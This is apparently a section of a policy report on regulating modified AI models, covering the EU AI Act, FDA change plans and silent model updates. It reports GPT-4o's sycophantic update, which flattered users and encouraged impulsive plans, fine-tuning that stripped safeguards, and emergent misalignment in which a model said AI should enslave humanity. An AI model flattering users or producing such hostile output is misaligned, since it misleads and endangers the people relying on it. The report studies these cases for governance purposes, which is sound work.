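In March 2026, Cursor announced Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, without mentioning that it was built on another company's model, according to Dataconomy. Users spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed the connection after they pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said about a quarter of the compute used to make the finished model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's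 own training.

On that account, Cursor used three times the original model's compute, while the threshold is one third. Robinson's figure is approximate, and some of Cursor's compute may not count under the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, which might exclude some of the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning. But Cursor's countable compute would have to be a ninth of what Robinson's account implies for Composer 2 to fall to the threshold.

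The training went well beyond ordinary fine-tuning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated versions of its own product, rewarding correct and concise solutions.

Scores rose by different amounts on different tests. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor ran both models, but Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi, which would leave almost no gain. The two larger gains are probably enough for a "significant change" in capabilities, the standard for which the one-third criterion is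 a proxy.

The model also clearly changed hands. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through another company's hosted platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. Nothing in the statement suggests that Cursor was training the model on Moonshot's behalf.

### Is a coding model general-purpose?

Cursor's best argument may be that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The company calls it specialised, and the Commission exempts models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The AI Office listed coding-only models as an example of such models in its preliminary work on the guidelines.

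Hacker and Holweg dispute that example in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that because code runs hospitals, banks and cars, a model that can write all of it covers many tasks and sectors, even though it outputs only code. They would exempt only tools for tasks like syntax correction or autocompletion within one language and field.

The final guidelines favour their view. The Commission's list of narrow models includes models for chess, weather and transcription but not coding, and the Commission treated code as a form of text. Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, and it started from a general-purpose model. Cursor would have to show that training had removed most of that generality.

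Hacker and Holweg also propose a way to identify the provider without any calculation. Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk AI system becomes its provider, and they would apply the same rule to general-purpose models. Cursor sold the model under its own name, so under their proposal it might be a provider even if it had done much less training. The Commission has not adopted this rule for models.

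### Does Composer also pass 10^25?

If Cursor is a provider, the next step is to decide whether its model carries systemic risk. Neither company has published a compute total, but the Commission's formula allows a rough estimate.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so 32 billion is the better value for P. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi K2.5, reports that the model was built by pre-training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. A guide by Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the base model. If this figure refers to K2, the total is 30.5 trillion. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's published compute breakdown for its next model gives K2 and K2.5 equal shares, which supports this reading because two runs of about 15 trillion tokens would use about the same compute.

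The base then comes to 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out Moonshot's own post-training, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

The next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and the company attributes 85% of its compute to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. (Cursor has since become Grok Build.)

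| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the Kimi base, by Cursor's account | About 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's compute as a multiple of the base | 3 | 5.7 |
| Line for becoming a provider | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Base compute (estimate) | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cursor's compute (estimate) | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total (estimate) | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

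Both totals are above the EU's 10^25 threshold and well below California's 10^26. But a company could object to having to count training that somebody else paid for.

The answer is in the guidelines' annex. The main text refers readers to paragraph 116 for the meaning of cumulative training compute, but the definition is in paragraph 119. Under paragraph 121, a company that starts training from an existing model's weights must include the compute that produced those weights in its total. Moonshot's share therefore counts toward Cursor's total.

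On these estimates the rule makes no difference, because Cursor's own compute exceeds 10^25 without Moonshot's. It would matter if the base model had been trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens in all. Cursor's share of Composer 2's compute would then be about 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, just over it.

Kimi K2.5 seems to be below 10^25, so the presumption that a modified model inherits systemic risk probably doesn't apply to Composer. Composer would instead qualify as a systemic-risk model through its own compute total. If Moonshot's uncounted training brought Kimi K2.5 above 10^25, Cursor would face the same duties through the presumption.

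If Cursor offers Composer in the Union, it would therefore have had to notify the Commission. It could argue in the notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but that would be difficult because Cursor described Composer 2 as a frontier-level coding model and reported a CursorBench score only 2.6 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A better argument would be that leading models are stronger outside coding.

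It is also unclear whether Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are one model or two. Under the Commission's interpretation, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, which Cursor did not carry out.

The AI Office does not appear to have taken a public position on either model. The duties already applied when Cursor released Composer 2, but the Commission could not fine anyone until five months later.

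### Small changes with large effects

Composer is an easy case because the change was huge. The one-third test is weaker for small changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a compute threshold would miss modifications that use little compute but may still increase risk, such as a small amount of fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

Several experiments support this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, for less than $0.20. The share of 330 harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from about 2% before fine-tuning to about 89% after.

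Training examples need not look dangerous to make a model behave harmfully. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked eight questions unrelated to code, the altered model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none, and models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

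Training that uses little compute can also raise a model's ability. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned version solved 15. By the Commission's method of estimating compute from chips and time, the training used roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 2,700 times less than the lower of the two fallback thresholds.

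For a model like Kimi K2.5, the one-third threshold corresponds to about 10 trillion tokens of further training. Betley's 6,000 exercises would come to a few million tokens. No plausible lower fraction would cover changes that small without also covering almost every company that fine-tunes a model.

Some methods can change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no compute and no conventional training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's concern that the one-third proxy may miss knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in the weights, and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs.

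These results are less damaging for closed models than they look. Qi and Betley both altered models through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI still controlled the weights and could screen the training data or withdraw the altered model. Nobody has that control over a model with open weights. The s1 result may also be less serious, because a thousand examples probably brought out ability that the original model already had. Moonshot could look for such hidden ability before it published a model, but it could not have tested for whatever Cursor's trillions of extra operations per weight would add.

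The Commission relies on much the same distinction, arguing that above the one-third line the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the modification will change systemic risk. This implies that below the line it usually can. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, gives reason to doubt that implication. The researchers know of no technique that can put bounds in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

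### Measuring behaviour instead

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a more direct approach. A tester could run the original and the altered model on the same tasks and compare their overall scores, or compare their answers question by question. The second comparison can reveal a change that overall scores hide, because two models may both get 70% while failing on different questions. It would also catch changes made with little compute, if the tests covered the behaviour that had changed.

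As with a test-score trigger for updates under SB 53, the drawback is that companies would have to run tests to learn whether the rules applied. The paper suggests compute and the amount of training data as cheaper substitutes, but recommends experiments to find out how well these predict changes in behaviour. It sets no numerical threshold because it treats that as a matter of policy and law.

Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check on whether the change creates a new risk or increases an existing one. Their example is a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Under the one-third criterion alone, that company would not count as a provider. Nobody would then have to assess the result, because the original provider did not make the change and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act.

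### The Commission's reply

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is deliberately high so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's obligations, and that the guidelines are meant to give them legal certainty. Compute also has an advantage over a risk assessment because a company can check it before starting work.

There is also a practical argument for the Commission's threshold. Someone who strips a model's safeguards to commit a crime will not notify the Commission first, so a lower threshold would mostly add paperwork for hospitals, banks and software firms whose changes are harmless.

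The criterion is also only indicative. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat the hate-speech company as a provider even though it used little compute. But in the FAQ the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that sentence would have a fair complaint if the Commission later applied the broader test to it.

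A compute threshold suits the documentation duties better than the Article 55 duties. A modifier that exceeds it has probably used a great deal of new data, which is the subject of the copyright policy and training summary. The Article 55 duties concern danger, and the experiments above show that a model can become more dangerous with very little data. The Commission could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and add a separate test, based on what the change does, for modifications of models with systemic risk.

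The Commission could do so without new legislation. It has committed to reviewing the guidelines when practical experience, enforcement or changes in technology make that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. With Composer 2, it now has the practical experience it lacked when it wrote the guidelines.

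## Changes approved in advance: high-risk AI systems and medical devices

The Commission's one-third test measures a change by the compute used to make it, regardless of how the change affects the model. Regulators can instead require a developer to describe, before selling a product, the changes it expects to make and to show that the product will still be acceptable afterwards. The developer can then make those changes without another assessment, but any other significant change requires one. The EU AI Act uses this design for high-risk AI systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a stricter version for medical devices.

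Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use, not on the size of the model inside it. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or if it helps keep such a product safe. In both cases the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

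Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements. Providers do this themselves for most of the listed uses. Some biometric systems need an independent certifier, known as a notified body, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification if it stays within what the provider assessed.

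The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with the customer already using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

The new assessment need not repeat every test. The Act borrows the concept from EU product law, and Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Commission's guide to that law lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests of anything the change did not affect.

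Under the same guide, the test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The Act's test is only whether compliance is "affected", which on its face includes improvements. A vendor that retrains a system to make fewer mistakes has affected its compliance with the accuracy requirement. Regulators will probably read the two tests together, because Recital 128 presents the Act's rule as following the established one. Even so, a cautious vendor might put off a useful update.

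### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, or to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, so a provider cannot simply reserve the right to update its product.

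Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A hiring tool that adjusts itself every day to recruiters' choices fits this description. A tool that engineers retrain by hand each quarter may not, but its vendor can rely on the definition of substantial modification instead, because the vendor planned the retraining and assessed it at the outset.

Providers can therefore choose how wide a range of future changes the first assessment covers. A wider assessment costs more before launch but covers more later updates. A narrower one, Schnurr observes, leaves more of the reassessment to whoever makes the changes. Most providers of listed systems assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to approve the range before the system goes on sale, and an authority can challenge it only later.

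### Applying the test to a hiring system

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If these changes were not anticipated in the initial assessment, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions all differ from the original ones.

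Schnurr also describes four smaller changes, and leaves their status open. The table sets out what the answer would probably depend on.

| Change to the hiring system | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises, not only entry-level ones | Whether the stated purpose was hiring in general or only those jobs |
| The HR department retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Whether the assessment covered retraining, and any shift in accuracy between demographic groups |
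| The HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings it offers |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Whether the assessment allowed for a replacement and set limits on its performance |

The third change, a lower cut-off, involves no new code or training data, so a compute threshold would not cover it. But it can affect who gets an interview as much as retraining can.

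Plans that work for each product separately can also fail when the products are used together. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery, another uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a given score now describes a slightly different group of patients, so the ward alarm may perform worse though it hasn't been changed, every vendor has kept to its plan, and none has a duty to reassess.

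Small updates can also add up. An earlier European Parliament version of the definition, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", while the final text refers to "a change". Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could restore some of the lost protection by periodically checking whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though this would add to companies' costs. Otherwise, Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that vendors are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three would benefit from this reading, though that does not affect the merits of the argument.

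### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose a recruitment firm licenses Larkfield's chat assistant and builds a tool that sends it a job description and CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm has trained nothing, so it is far below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider of the model. But it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, so it must meet every requirement for a high-risk system, including the conformity assessment.

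Some uses are harder to classify. If all of a company's employees can use Larkfield's assistant, HR staff may use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, while still ranking the candidates by hand. Schnurr doubts that the Act gives a clear answer in such cases, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. Schnurr also finds no requirement that a company tell the original provider when it modifies a system, so Larkfield might never learn that its assistant was sorting job applications.

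Once another company takes over as provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help its successor. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that refuses. A provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

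A blanket ban in the terms of service may not keep the original provider from being treated as a high-risk provider itself. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), classification under the Commission's draft guidelines takes into account how a company actually presents its product. If Larkfield's marketing or sample code made recruitment uses foreseeable, forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough.

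### Systems already on sale before the rules apply

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its drafters blamed delays in producing technical standards and appointing national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had proposed to tie the start to the availability of standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

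Systems that go on sale before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, which may never happen. The European Commission's *Recital 177* justifies this on the grounds that it provides legal certainty and lets customers keep using the systems they have. It treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

The 2026 amendment widened this exemption in two ways. It moved the cut-off along with the start date, so a hiring tool first sold in 2027 is now exempt when under the old timetable it would not have been. The amendment's recitals also make clear that one sale is enough to exempt a whole product line. If a vendor lawfully sells its tool to a single customer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to others for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor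 whose first sale comes a day later needs the assessment before it can sell.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one has changed them. Private employers and banks face no such final date.

The exemption gives vendors a reason not to change their products. A vendor that redesigns its tool to remove a bias takes on the full set of duties, while one that ignores the bias does not. Commercial pressure limits this effect, because customers expect updates and few AI products go unchanged for long.

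An exempt system also has no initial conformity assessment, and therefore no list of planned changes, so its vendor apparently can't use the exception for changes fixed in advance. The vendor could voluntarily carry out an assessment to get a baseline, but that would involve much of the work the exemption was meant to spare it.

Recital 177 refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", but the operative article mentions only design. A vendor that started marketing an unchanged hiring tool for dismissals could therefore argue that the old exemption still covered it. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since the new use could do more harm than many redesigns.

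### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The FDA has more practical experience with approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the agency when it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months.

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so the manufacturer needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan. The device must be safe and effective as first sold, even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes.

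Section 515C also guards against gradual drift. Many new devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has been changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised.

The FDA's guidance for AI software divides a plan into three parts. The table applies them to a hypothetical program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and works with two brands of scanner.

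| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Hypothetical X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in specific terms | Support for a third brand of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will gather data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks | Collect 400 new images that played no part in training; release only if the program finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs on every brand |
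| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Learning the third brand could make results worse on the first two, so every test covers all three |

If the retrained program finds only 90% of collapsed lungs on the new scanner, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect pneumonia as well, it needs a new submission, however well the program does in tests, because the plan covers only collapsed lungs.

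This method was in use before the statute. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that coaches medical staff through taking ultrasound images of the heart. Its developer had used such a plan to provide for later modifications.

Outsiders can't easily judge what the plans contain. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that both older and recent FDA submissions lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate a model's reliability and how it changes. This matters less than it would in Europe, because FDA staff review the plan before they authorise the device, whereas a European vendor of hiring software writes its own list of permitted changes and then assesses itself against it.

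Guidance under the EU's medical device law already gives examples of significant and insignificant software changes, with a flowchart for deciding between them. Schnurr recommends that the AI Office similarly publish lists of changes that do and do not count, written for engineers as well as lawyers.

### Could the method work for general-purpose models?

A plan of this kind needs a baseline. The X-ray program has one purpose, and its maker can measure how well it serves that purpose before and after each change. Schnurr argues that general-purpose systems lack such a baseline because nobody has assessed them for a defined purpose, so the Act's rules on substantial modification do not apply to them in the same way. Agents make this harder because an assistant with access to a company's files and email may begin to do high-risk work, such as screening job candidates, as one step in a broader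 task, without anyone having decided to use it for that.

The impact assessment would be the hardest part to write, because fine-tuning can have unpredicted effects. Training GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, made it hostile in conversations about other things, but a plan for that training would naturally have included tests of coding.

A narrower version still has some merit. A developer cannot list every use of its model, but the dangers that most concern regulators are much fewer, and it can test for them after each change. Larkfield could declare that over the next six months it will run reinforcement learning monthly, using no more than 10^25 operations in total, and connect the model to a named set of tools. It would also set in advance its tests for help with weapons, hacking and evasion of control, and the scores that would stop a release. A change outside the declared plan, or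 a score above a limit, would lead to a full risk assessment.

The model reports under the EU's Code of Practice already contain parts of such a plan, but a company that files a report gets nothing comparable to the FDA's permission to proceed. A regulator that approved Larkfield's plan would be accepting its tests as adequate, which is a bigger commitment for a general-purpose model than for an X-ray program. The regulator would at least have to specify how much computation the model can use during testing, because a low limit can hide dangerous abilities.

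The method looks more promising for single-purpose products that run on a general-purpose model. The vendor of a hiring tool cannot foresee how the next version of Larkfield's model will behave, but it can commit to adopting that version only if the complete tool passes the same accuracy and fairness tests as before. This works only if the vendor knows when the underlying model has changed. Article 25 requires the vendor to have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and that agreement could include notice of updates. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights.

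## Changes to a model already in service, and how often developers retest

A company whose product runs on someone else's model needs to know about important changes to that model, but even the developer may not know which changes are important. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, to be fairly subtle, but withdrew it within days of release.

### The GPT-4o update

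The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage quickly, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

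The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

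Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results and released the update.

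Afterwards the company promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this one, and had included too little detail about the changes in its release notes.

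Few of the legal triggers described so far would have helped. SB 53, which was not yet law, requires a new report on a "substantially modified" version, but that report covers catastrophic risk, and flattery is far less severe. The EU's one-third test applies only when another company modifies the model. The update was not unusual, as OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks.

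### Matching the model in service to the tested one

The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the faulty update, so users could not tell from the name which version they were using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far outsiders can detect such changes. It defines a silent update as a change in how a deployed system behaves without a matching public disclosure. The change may come from new training, a modified safety filter, or new rules for deciding which model answers a request.

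One scorecard covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions were about topics such as version names, release notes, the retirement of old models and the link between safety reports and particular versions. Seven hosts, which run other developers' models on their own machines, were scored on four separate questions.

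The nine developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). The companies scored well for publishing information but poorly for tying it to the model that customers receive.

| What outsiders could find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 |
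| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to check that the model in service is the one tested | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the exact version tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but it means some scores do not describe the released model.

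The more common problem is that published test results are not tied to a specific version of the model. GPT-5's system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify which dated version produced them, even though developers who use the API can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025.

The model behind a general name can also change. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over 19 months, it served ten documented releases under that name. A company that tested its product on "deepseek-chat" at the start and never changed its own code would have been running a different model by the end.

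The same model can also behave differently depending on the host. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the missing links are technically feasible because one host, Replicate, already provides something close to them. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A tester who records the hash can later request the identical version. The customer still has to trust the host to run the files that match the label, so the hash reveals changes only if the host is honest.

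Outsiders could instead run their own tests, but the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses against building competing products. Cohere, which scored the highest percentage on the transparency questions that applied to it, explicitly forbids benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance.

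One limit of the study is that one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. Another limit is that the study used only public evidence, so a zero means that outsiders could find nothing. A company may keep careful internal records that would have earned the point.

The scorecard measures whether people outside the company could notice a silent update, not how many silent updates occur. DeepSeek's ten releases are known because the company published them, so they show that a model can change while its name stays the same, even when the company discloses the changes.

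The gap is also narrower for some regulators than for the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a provider's internal records and test its models directly. Customers, researchers and the California agencies that receive companies' reports have no comparable power and must rely on what a developer chooses to publish.

### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases like "material change" with three measurable triggers, each with its own duty. They leave the exact thresholds open.

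| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a dangerous ability it did not have before | Full re-evaluation under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and possibly a fresh look at who counts as the provider |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move further from the old ones than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
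| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety filters, search databases, routing between models, tools, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

To test for drift, a developer could put the same 10,000 prompts to the old and new versions of a model, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far the new answers as a group differ from the old ones. Because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, the developer would first have to compare the old version with itself and set the limit for drift above that ordinary variation.

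The capability trigger would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, because benchmark scores and refusals don't measure flattery. The drift trigger might have caught it, since testers had noticed a change in tone and style, but only if the prompts included the kind of personal conversation in which the model misbehaved. Even then, the developer would only have had to document the change, which could have warned customers but would not have stopped the launch.

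The component trigger would have covered the emergency edit to the system prompt that Sunday night. It would not have delayed the repair, because the disclosure is due afterwards.

Graduated duties are the best feature of the proposal. Developers adjust prompts and filters constantly, and a full safety assessment for each edit would be absurd, whereas a log entry takes little effort. The log would also help an investigator identify which change caused a problem. Some entries would need careful wording, because a detailed description of a new safety filter could help people get round it.

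The cited legal provisions fit the capability trigger less well. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, so the trigger would create no duty for other models. Article 25, which Abraham and Bucknall also cite, sets out who counts as the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. An increase in a chatbot's abilities does not by itself give it a high-risk use.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that a company that knows the test prompts could game the tests by keeping the model's answers to those prompts steady while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They also expect companies to resist, because the triggers would raise costs and take away some of the freedom that vague wording now allows. The scheme suits models that a company serves from its own machines.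 They leave models that anyone can download and alter to later work.

### Changes that use no training compute

Most items in the component trigger change what a model does without changing its weights. Existing thresholds miss them because the compute used in training stays the same.

The clearest case is a change in the amount of inference, the computation a model performs when it responds. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training with a single quick answer might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation at inference. AISI's simulated cyberattack showed that the effect is real.

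Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, raises the limit on its released model from 10,000 tokens per answer to a million. Assume the model uses 200 billion weights for each token and each weight requires about two operations. A million-token answer then takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or two billionths of the 2 × 10^26 used in training. The higher limit does not change the model's legal compute total, although the model may now finish tasks it used to leave unfinished.

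New tools can also change a model's risks, as when a model that could only produce text gains the ability to run code, browse the web or send email. Ansari calls the software around the model "agentic scaffolding" and argues that an agent's ability comes from the scaffolding as much as from the model. A system prompt takes even less work to change, since it is only text, but OpenAI used one when it needed to change GPT-4o's behaviour within hours.

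Ansari finds that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and President Biden's revoked order do not address inference. In the EU, however, once a model is above the threshold, the Code of Practice lets a company tie its lighter tests to new tools or more inference compute. The gap is larger for models below the threshold, because no amount of inference will move them above it. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

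There is another gap when someone other than the developer makes the change. A software firm that builds an agent on Larkfield's model chooses the agent's instructions, tools and number of attempts. The firm has used no training compute, so it is far below the EU's one-third threshold, and Larkfield may know little about what the firm has built. Ansari therefore distinguishes the developer from the company that deploys a model, the user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds the scaffolding, since any of them might make a system more dangerous.

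Regulators could attach duties to inference. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, though this doesn't guarantee that the technology would withstand someone trying to defeat it. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

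Monitoring individual requests would also expose what people ask, which is a more serious privacy problem than a report on one training run. A log of changes to the system avoids most of this problem because it records what the company did and nothing about its users. That is a good reason to prefer the component trigger to closer monitoring of inference.

A developer can also try to anticipate these changes by testing with generous budgets and tools before release. This helps, but tools keep improving after the test. OpenAI's governance framework therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use, which implies that a model needs testing more than once.

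### Retesting by effective compute

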